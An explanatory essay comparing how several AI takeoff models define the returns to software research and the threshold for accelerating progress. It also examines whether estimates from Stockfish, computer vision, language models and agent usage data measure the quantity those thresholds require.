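A takeoff model simulates how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research on it. Most such models contain some version of the idea production function, but the notation varies, and the same letter can mean different things in different models. A reader can find the threshold in an unfamiliar model from how fast software improves with a given research input and how much that input rises when software improves. Together they give an exponent on the software level, which determines whether progress speeds up.

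### One field, four numbers

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. The returns to research, λ/β, are then 1.2. Whitfill and Wu would add φ and λ instead, which gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Ord's r, 1 + λ − β, is also 1.1. Li and colleagues mostly work with λ − β, which is 0.1.

All four numbers describe the same automated loop, in which dA/dt is proportional to A^1.1 and g_A is proportional to A^0.1. The threshold is 1 for the first exponent and 0 for the second. The right threshold for a published exponent therefore depends on whether the left side of its equation is a rate of change or a growth rate.

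Ord's r and the returns to research are related by

Ord's r = 1 + β·(λ/β − 1)

In the example, Ord's r is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. Returns and Ord's r cross 1 together because β is positive, but Ord's r is only β times as far from 1, so converting one into the other requires knowing β. A field with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 also has returns of 1.2, but Ord's r is only 1.05.

The difference matters when r goes into a formula. In the example, the doubling-time factor for returns to research, 2^(λ(1/r−1)), is 93%, but mistakenly using Ord's 1.1 gives 96%. The formula for Ord's r, 2^(1−r), also gives 93%, but mistakenly using 1.2 gives 87%. These errors compound with each doubling. With the correct factor, the number of doublings grows without limit as it approaches a date about 15 times as far away as the end of the first doubling. The first mistake changes that multiple to about 27, and the second changes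 it to about 8.

The two quantities also differ when humans do the research. If human research effort grows by 10% a year, software in this field eventually grows by 12% a year, not 11%. The ratio λ/β is a property of the research field, so it applies whoever does the work, whereas Ord's r includes the growth of the AI workforce and so applies only when AI does the research.

Sometimes a published value is enough to tell which definition of r a paper uses. With λ at most 1 and β above 0, Ord's r is always below 2, so an r of 3 must follow another definition. Other values are consistent with both. Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give returns of 1.386 and an Ord's r of 1.39, because the two definitions agree when β is 1 and here it is very close to 1. Anyone who tested a conversion between the definitions on these estimates would therefore miss an error in it.

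The r in Davidson and Houlden's summary is the quantity they call r_cog in their equations, so its median of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4, not 1.2.

Li and colleagues point out that an initial doubling time of 4.5 months can describe either the current growth rate or the time the next doubling takes. These differ in an accelerating loop because growth speeds up during the doubling. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, software that would double in 4.5 months at a constant growth rate actually doubles in 3.94 months. The equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months if the 4.5 months refer to the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if they refer to the actual doubling.

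### Davidson's model from 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy simulates AI research together with the wider economy, and several later models borrowed parts of it. The report measures the resources behind an AI system in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the level of software. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten operations with 2020 software, the software level has risen tenfold.

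The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and AI can do a growing share of the tasks. The software research function gives the flow of research input in each time step, and a semi-endogenous growth equation like Jones's converts this input into better software.

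Davidson set the default returns to software research at 1.25, below what the empirical evidence suggested. Epoch AI notes that this value alone does not determine whether software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware, which Davidson called a "software singularity". Software research in the model also needs capital, so if capital is fixed too, a 1% improvement in software raises research input by less than 1%, even after full automation. With returns of 1.25, that improvement would have to raise research input by more than 0.8% for progress to accelerate.

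The size of the rise depends on the mix of inputs, which changes as software improves. The model therefore has no fixed threshold for the returns, and one has to run the simulation to see what happens.

Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating Davidson's model for this moves the median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

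### GATE: research input measured in dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI development to a model of the world economy. Software, S, is the number of operations with early-2025 software that one operation is now worth, so it starts at 1. Apart from a ceiling on software, the equation is

g_S = θ·S^(−φ_S)·I^(λ_S)

where I is the number of dollars spent on software research per year. The input is therefore a flow, but a flow of money rather than of researchers.

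The left side is a growth rate, so φ_S is the quantity that Jones calls β, not Jones's φ. The default φ_S is 0.32, which Epoch AI derived using a λ of 0.4 for research labour. Jones's φ is therefore 1 − 0.32, or 0.68, and adding λ gives 1.08, which is above Whitfill and Wu's threshold of 1. Adding λ to φ_S by mistake gives 0.72, which is below the threshold and reverses the answer.

The λ of 0.4 is based on Erdil and colleagues' work on the chess program Stockfish. They also found returns of roughly 1.25 across several kinds of software, and dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives the β of 0.32.

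Epoch AI then adjusts λ because the input is money. It assumes that 1% more spending raises research labour by only about 0.35%, so λ_S is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. (One table in the documentation gives 0.0625 as the default instead. That is probably a slip, because it matches the low end of the range for hardware, and the calculation of θ uses 0.14.)

The model has returns of 1.25 to research labour and 0.44 (0.14/0.32) to research spending. We can't compare either number with 1 until we know how the corresponding input responds to better software.

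In this equation, a dollar buys the same amount of research however good AI becomes. Better software affects research only through the economy. It lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and a hypothetical planner decides how much of that output to spend on research. Ignoring the ceiling, software growth accelerates only if each 1% improvement in software leads the planner to spend at least 2.3% more on software research (0.32/0.14).

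If spending stays constant, software growth must slow. It starts at 70% a year in the default settings. By the time software is ten times better, the same spending produces only about 34% growth a year, before allowing for the ceiling. Keeping growth at 70% would take 193 times the initial spending, or almost $1 trillion a year instead of $5 billion.

Epoch AI defends the use of money partly by arguing that total investment becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over research from people. That is reasonable, but it also undermines the default λ_S. Extra spending buys relatively little research labour today because good human researchers are scarce. Money spent on AI researchers would buy more research labour every time software improved. If research labour per dollar rose in proportion to S, the condition at constant spending would again be λ/β > 1, and the returns of 1.25 would satisfy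 it. *GATE* therefore omits the basic software loop, so its simulations provide little evidence about whether software could accelerate by itself.

No ratio of exponents determines the outcome in the complete model, because the planner chooses spending and the software finds the best path numerically. The AI Futures Project adds that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims their model is designed to describe progress well after AI research is fully automated.

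### How a ceiling moves the threshold

GATE also limits how good software can become. It multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches its maximum, S_max:

(ln S_max − ln S)/(ln S_max − ln S_0)

where S_0 is the starting level of software. Because this factor falls with every improvement, it slows growth long before software gets close to the maximum. For the growth rate to rise, the exponent on S in the growth-rate equation now has to exceed

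1/ln(S_max/S)

instead of 0. To see the effect on an automated loop, take the field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, where the exponent is 0.1. If software can improve at most 10,000-fold, the exponent has to exceed 0.109 at the start. Progress therefore slows immediately, even though λ/β is 1.2. It would have to be about 1.22 for any acceleration at all, if β stays at 0.5.

If software can improve at most 100,000-fold, the exponent has to exceed only 0.087 at first. Progress then accelerates until software is about 4.5 times better, and slows after that. Both maximums appear as the default in GATE's documentation, one in a table and the other in the text. Epoch AI considers anything from 50-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

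In Davidson and Houlden's model, any r_cog above 1 produces some acceleration before software nears its ceiling, but with Epoch AI's method, an r slightly above 1 may not produce any. So the meaning of a published r also depends on how the model handles the limits of software.

### The AI Futures Project's model and research taste

The newer model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, gives a central role to "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model measures software, S, by the training compute it saves. Multiplying S by the compute used in training gives effective compute, the model's main measure of AI ability.

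The research input is again a flow, research effort, which equals taste, T, multiplied by the rate at which the company gets experiments done, X. Software improves according to

dS/dt ∝ T·X·S^(1−β)

X depends on both coding labour and compute, which are slight complements (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87), so better coding helps less and less on fixed hardware. Taste avoids this limit because it multiplies X. An AI system with better taste gets more out of each experiment, however few the hardware allows.

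Suppose each doubling of effective compute doubles taste m times. If hardware and X are fixed, T is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress accelerates if

m > β

The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity". At its median values, m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, progress would slow down. The estimate of m relies on historical data about how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various measures. The project describes its estimate of β as fairly aggressive, meaning favourable to fast progress.

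Research effort has an exponent of 1 in the equation, so λ is 1 and λ/β is 3.2. A 1% improvement in software raises research effort by only 0.248%, so the quantity to compare with 1 is 3.2 × 0.248, or 0.79. Looking only at λ/β would be misleading here because 3.2 is far above the usual threshold.

The model's results also use an unusual kind of doubling. The AI Futures Project reports b, the length of each doubling of "AI R&D uplift" relative to the one before. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software research. If taste is the only thing that improves,

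b = 2^(β/m − 1)

which is 1.2 at the median values, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But research speed needs about four doublings of software to double once (1/0.248), and each of those takes only 5% longer than the one before. Comparing this b with a factor for software doublings from another model would make the AI Futures Project look more pessimistic than it is.

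Counting doublings of research speed has the advantage that, in the basic loop, the ratio between successive doubling times depends only on r, the returns to research. Research speed is proportional to A^λ, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last, where r = λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of research speed takes 89% as long as the last, compared with 93% for doublings of software.

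The older takeoff model for *AI 2027* used this formula. It held hardware fixed, so acceleration required r > 1, and it set r to 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another. These values give b = 0.78 and b = 0.64. Both values of r came from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from an AI system that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research. The AI Futures Project says it estimated r crudely.

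Its newer estimates are very uncertain too. In 38% of the simulations b is below 1, so improving taste would be enough for acceleration, and in 17% it is below 0.7. Progress in the full model can still be fast when b is above 1, because hardware keeps growing, and more hardware also improves taste by raising effective compute. If hardware grows at a constant rate and we count only this effect on taste, software at the median values eventually grows 3.7 times as fast as hardware.

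### What changed in 2026

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project revised its estimates of research taste after seeing early results from a new evaluation. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised the speed at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the ratio between the best and the median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. In the model, m is proportional to the speed times the logarithm of the ratio, so these changes raise m by 16%. If m was 0.248 before and β is still 0.315, m is now about 0.29 and b about 1.07, so progress through taste alone would still slow down, but only just.

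Another of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, uses 3 for the speed and 4 for the ratio. With the same β, this would put m at about 0.38 and b at 0.89, so progress would accelerate. A modest disagreement about one number can therefore put two people who work on the same model on different sides of the threshold. The median b by itself is weak evidence about whether a software intelligence explosion would happen.

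The update also simulates the training run that a company needs before it can use an improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. This addresses a weakness of the 2025 version, in which a constant b of 0.5 implied infinite progress within twice the length of the first doubling. Ord's result on delays rules that out unless training runs can become arbitrarily short.

The AI Futures Model also has a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which describes whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete) get easier. This factor is easy to mistake for β or b, but it affects when the loop closes, whereas m and β determine whether taste alone makes progress accelerate afterwards. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to this factor,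 which can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't separate research taste from engineering, and its author uses it to forecast when automation arrives, not how fast takeoff would be.

### Conversion table

In the table, ε is the percentage by which research input rises when software improves by 1% and hardware is fixed. Other symbols keep their meanings from each model, except α, which is always the weight on labour. The cumulative definition in the Forethought report by Eth and Davidson matches λ/β exactly if λ is 1, or on a balanced growth path. For the two models without a stated threshold, the last column gives the condition for acceleration at a given moment.

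| Model | Software | Research input | Exponents | Stated condition | In λ and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, basic loop | A | E = c·A | λ, β | r > 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Ord | A | L = C·A | λ, β | r > 1, with r = 1 + λ − β | λ/β > 1 |
| Li and colleagues | A | E = k·A | λ, β | r > 1, or λ − β > 0 | λ/β > 1 |
| Forethought | Software level | Cumulative research | r | r > 1 | λ/β > 1, if λ = 1 |
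| Davidson and Houlden | S | Labour L and compute C | λ, α, β | r_cog > 1 | λα/β > 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ above 1 | A | Labour and compute | λ, φ | φ + λ > 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ equal to 1 | A | Labour and compute | λ, φ, α | φ + αλ > 1 | λα/β > 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ below 1 | A | Labour and compute | λ, φ | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| Tadepalli | A | Human and AI labour | λ, β, η, μ | r_E > 1 and r_C > 1 | λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1 |
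| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | A | Research effort in linked fields | λ and β for each field | Feedback outweighs diminishing returns | For software and chips, both automated: sum of the two λ/β > 1 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Software efficiency | Capital, labour and effective compute | Returns of 1.25 | None, simulated | λε/β > 1 |
| *GATE* | S | I, dollars per year | λ_S = λ per dollar, φ_S = β | None, solved numerically | λε/β > 1, higher with a ceiling |
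| AI Futures Project, taste only | S | Taste × experiments | m, β | m > β, or b < 1 | λε/β > 1, with λ = 1 and ε = m |

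## Do published estimates measure the r that the condition needs?

Nobody has observed a fully automated research loop, so researchers estimate r from past software progress, which came mostly from people working while hardware grew quickly. The several estimates Tadepalli compares have central values between 0.8 and 4. Since the threshold is 1, an error of a factor of two or three in the data can change whether an estimate falls above or below it.

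### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its software level, A, by converting playing strength into computing time. Doubling Stockfish's computing time raises its Elo rating by about 99 points, so they counted a new version that is 99 points stronger as a doubling of A. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform that developers use to check proposed changes. They had daily data on effort and 255 observations of A.

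They fitted the idea production function to these data and allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit has λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In an automated loop with these exponents, each doubling of software would take 6% longer than the last. But the estimate is little more than one standard error below 1, so the data are also compatible with acceleration.

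Dividing the growth rates gives a very different r of about 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. If Stockfish had been on a balanced growth path with an r of 0.825, its efficiency would have grown by only 19% a year with the same growth in tests.

Growth can be this much faster in a young project that has not yet reached its balanced growth path. Suppose that over 11 years the number of tests grew by a steady 23% a year and efficiency grew by an average of 55% a year. With the fitted exponents, efficiency must have grown at a continuously compounded rate of about 190% a year at first and 28% at the end. The starting stock of research would have equalled only about 1.1 years of work at the initial pace.

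The real path was less smooth than this. The jump in 2020 also raised average growth, and the fitted model can attribute part of that jump to random variation.

Stockfish's efficiency is close to the kind of output the loop needs, because it measures computing time saved while the program runs. The number of tests is a less suitable input. Each test requires both a proposed change and the computing power to try it, so we can't tell how much adding developers would achieve with the same computers. If computing power limits the number of tests, the returns to labour alone are below 0.825.

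Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data show that effort matters. A test of the hypothesis that λ is 0, meaning that effort has no effect, gives a p-value of about 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, which was about 16 times as probable under this model as under one without research effort. However, developers may run more tests when the project looks promising, so progress may partly cause effort. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

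Epoch AI calls the chess result weak evidence against acceleration, but gives it more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the data are better.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

In most fields, the only available figure for software progress is an average over several years. Erdil and colleagues combined such averages with the number of authors publishing in each field. They studied four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) and linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints).

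| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time behind it. They combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

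They estimated the medians using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using data. Their starting range for r was wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37. A single growth rate for each field narrowed it a great deal, partly because they also assumed from the start that research and software typically grow exponentially together. That assumption pulls the medians towards the ratios of growth rates, so the close agreement between the two columns for computer vision is not independent evidence that the field was on a balanced growth path.

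Computer vision based on deep learning was a young field in 2012, and its estimated r could be too high for the same reason as in chess. It could also be too low, because some of the relevant research probably came from people working on related problems. A new field starts with few people, so their number grows much faster than the number in that larger group.

Like the US productivity data, these data can't give λ and β separately. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation shows why:

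ln g_A = ln θ + λ·ln E − β·ln A

To estimate λ, we would need research effort to change while the software level stayed the same, or at least changed in a different pattern. If both grow exponentially, ln E and ln A rise together in straight lines, so a higher β exactly offsets a higher λ. Estimating λ was easier for chess because the number of tests and the program's strength moved less closely together.

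For computer vision, λ has a median of 1.41 and a 90% range of 0.29 to 6.02. This is very weak evidence that λ is above 1, and so is the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use.

### From cheaper training to a larger workforce

The computer vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Neither directly determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips, and Epoch AI acknowledges that neither is exactly the quantity the threshold requires.

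If each 1% gain in training efficiency raises runtime efficiency by η%, then the r for the size of the workforce is η times the r for training. Davidson and Houlden estimate η from research on the best balance between model size and training data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency lets a developer reach the same ability with a smaller model that is two to four times cheaper to run. That puts η between 0.5 and 1, so a training r of 1.4 for computer vision becomes a workforce r between 0.7 and 1.4.

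They settle on about 1, then raise this to between 1 and 2 because there are other ways to make a trained model cheaper to run. For example, developers can train a smaller model to imitate it, remove its unneeded parts, or store its numbers less precisely.

Some direct evidence suggests that η was close to 1 in image recognition. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements showing that the computing power needed to run a system of fixed ability fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, while the power needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training.

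Developers can also use cheaper training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. To include this in r, we need to know how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as the better model. Davidson and Houlden consider a doubling of training efficiency that goes entirely into a more capable model. Small machine learning experiments suggest this is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

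The same r of 1.4 for training could therefore mean an r anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5 for the loop, even if 1.4 is right. Counting capability gains is reasonable, since greater capability clearly makes an AI researcher more useful. But whether r is above 1 then depends heavily on the exchange rate between quality and quantity.

### Progress that came from more computing power

Estimates so far compare software progress with the number of researchers, papers or tests. During the same years, AI researchers also gained much more computing power for experiments. If experiments contribute to progress, estimating r as the ratio of growth rates wrongly attributes some of the gains from computing power to researchers.

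Suppose research input depends on labour with weight α and on experiment compute with weight 1 − α, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. On a balanced growth path, where g_E is the growth rate of labour and g_C that of compute,

g_A/g_E = (λ/β)·(α + (1−α)·g_C/g_E)

In the automated loop, hardware is fixed, and λα/β has to exceed 1 for research to accelerate itself. Published estimates of r match λα/β only if experiment compute was constant in the historical data.

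With Davidson and Houlden's median values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the returns in the loop, λα/β, are 1.2. If labour and compute both grew by 40% a year, software would grow by 96%, and the ratio of software growth to labour growth would be 2.4. If compute grew twice as fast as labour, that ratio would be 3.6. The returns in the loop would be 1.2 in both cases.

A 2025 estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill shows how large this effect can be. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.85 a year and its spending on compute at about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill put the growth in training efficiency at about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29, well above the threshold.

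They also counted compute as an input, weighted by its share of research spending, which they estimated at about two thirds. Total research input then grew by about 1.15 a year, so λ/β is 0.96. If experiment compute stops growing and better software doesn't make experiments cheaper, r is 0.96 times labour's weight of one third, or 0.32. The same data can give an r of 1.29 or 0.32, depending on how we treat compute.

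Ho and Whitfill also used the number of published papers as the input. Tadepalli reports that this gave an r of 1.89 for language models (with a range of 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Multiplying the two estimates by one third gives 0.63 and 0.42.

This correction may be too severe. If each doubling of software also doubled the number of useful experiments that the same chips could run, the two paper-based estimates would not need it. The weight of two thirds is also uncertain, because a company's spending shares equal the true weights only under idealised market conditions.

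### How Davidson and Houlden get from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for several of these problems by adjusting the estimate for computer vision in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | × 1.45 | 4 |
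| Compute for experiments no longer grows | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new and larger scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, and OpenAI found 16 months when it tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to algorithms that work only at larger scales. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, which may also explain some of the difference.

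The last step follows them in lowering r steadily as software approaches its limits, which they place ten tenfold improvements away. An r of 1.7 then falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, and they expect about three by 2030.

The final value is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The upward steps multiply r by 2.9, and the downward steps then remove about 70% of the result. Small changes to individual steps can change the final r a lot. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce instead of 2, as the machine learning experiments suggest, the final r is 1.02. If it is worth 2.5, the final r is 1.5.

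The adjustment for experiment compute has an even larger effect. By the formula above, if α is 0.5 and compute grew as fast as labour, the correct adjustment is to halve r. The final estimate of r would then be about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter. They think the most important experiments are those near the scale of the largest models, and the number of these that a company can run has hardly increased. If it had not increased at all, no cut would be necessary. A cut of a quarter is correct if the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is plausible, but no data establish it, and if the number of useful experiments grew two thirds as fast, the final r would fall to about 0.95.

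They divide and multiply 1.2 by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They then spread probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. This is why they say progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial jump from automation. The 60% therefore reflects their judgement about the adjustments and is not a statistical result. Forethought's earlier report is similarly cautious, putting r at about 1 to 4 on past trends and about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant.

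### Research that headcounts miss

A company's headcount leaves out research done elsewhere. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that the number of academic researchers has probably grown more slowly than the staff of AI companies. If so, including academics would lower the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

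Counting only people as research input causes the opposite error if AI systems also contribute. Research effort then seems to grow more slowly than it does, and the estimate of r is too high.

This error was probably small until recently, but it is growing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

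We don't know how much those hours are worth. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Even a low value for agent time would reduce the estimate of r. Suppose an hour of agent time is worth a tenth of an hour of a researcher's time, and agents contributed almost nothing a year earlier. Agents then raise research input per employee by 31% within a year. If staff grows at a rate of 0.86 a year and software at 0.92, dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.07. Counting the agents as research input lowers r to 0.81. If an agent hour were worth as much as a researcher's hour,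 r would be 0.41.

Later data will therefore be harder to interpret unless companies also measure what their agents contribute. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, while its available compute grew significantly. An estimate based on 2026 data would need to separate the effects of people, agents and chips, which all increased together.

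### An estimate based on the cost of running models

Tadepalli's October 2026 calibration comes closer to measuring the right output. In that model, progress accelerates only if the efficiency returns, r_E, and the capability returns, r_C, are both above 1. To find r_E, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, which is about 0.86 a year.

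Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It uses the prices of models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates concern training.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
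|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a language model | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image recognition system | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Without the lowest of the four estimates, it would be about 1.26.

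That lowest estimate comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on the size of the training run. The rest came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs.

For a loop on fixed hardware, 0.09 is probably too low, because researchers could still discover methods that work especially well at the scale they already have. But the higher estimates may be too high, because some past gains appeared only as training runs became larger. Davidson and Houlden address this problem with their factor of 9/16.

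The capability returns, r_C, have a higher central estimate of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. They depend on how quickly AI takes over research tasks that only people can currently do. Tadepalli infers this rate from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli also estimates the share of research work that consists of very long tasks, but from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour would lower r_C to about 1.4.

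To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56%, capability returns were above 1 in 85%, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Efficiency growth mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

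Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and cover different periods. The estimate for the cost of running models uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025, while most of the staff data start in late 2022. But these periods largely avoid the problem of AI agents, whose running time overtook human working time at OpenAI only in 2026.

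More seriously, the model leaves out compute for experiments. Tadepalli partly allows for this by including higher rates of input growth, up to the 1.15 a year that Ho and Whitfill calculated. At that rate, r_E is 0.80. But this corrects only for the past contribution of growing compute. If experiments remain necessary and hardware is fixed, we also have to multiply r_E by the weight on labour, which gives 0.27 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third. The figure of 49% is therefore probably too high if experiments are an important bottleneck that better software doesn't relieve.

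### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will add little, because researchers, compute and software all improved together. They suggest experiments that change one input at a time. For example, a company could randomly give some of its researchers more compute than others and compare how much each group improves the software. This would help measure the weight on labour. Their estimate is either 0.96 or 0.32, depending on that weight.

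They also want to test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed supply of chips would hold back research much less. Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues' retraining study shows that controlled comparisons of this kind are possible, at least for older and smaller models. Testing an innovation at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could do it.
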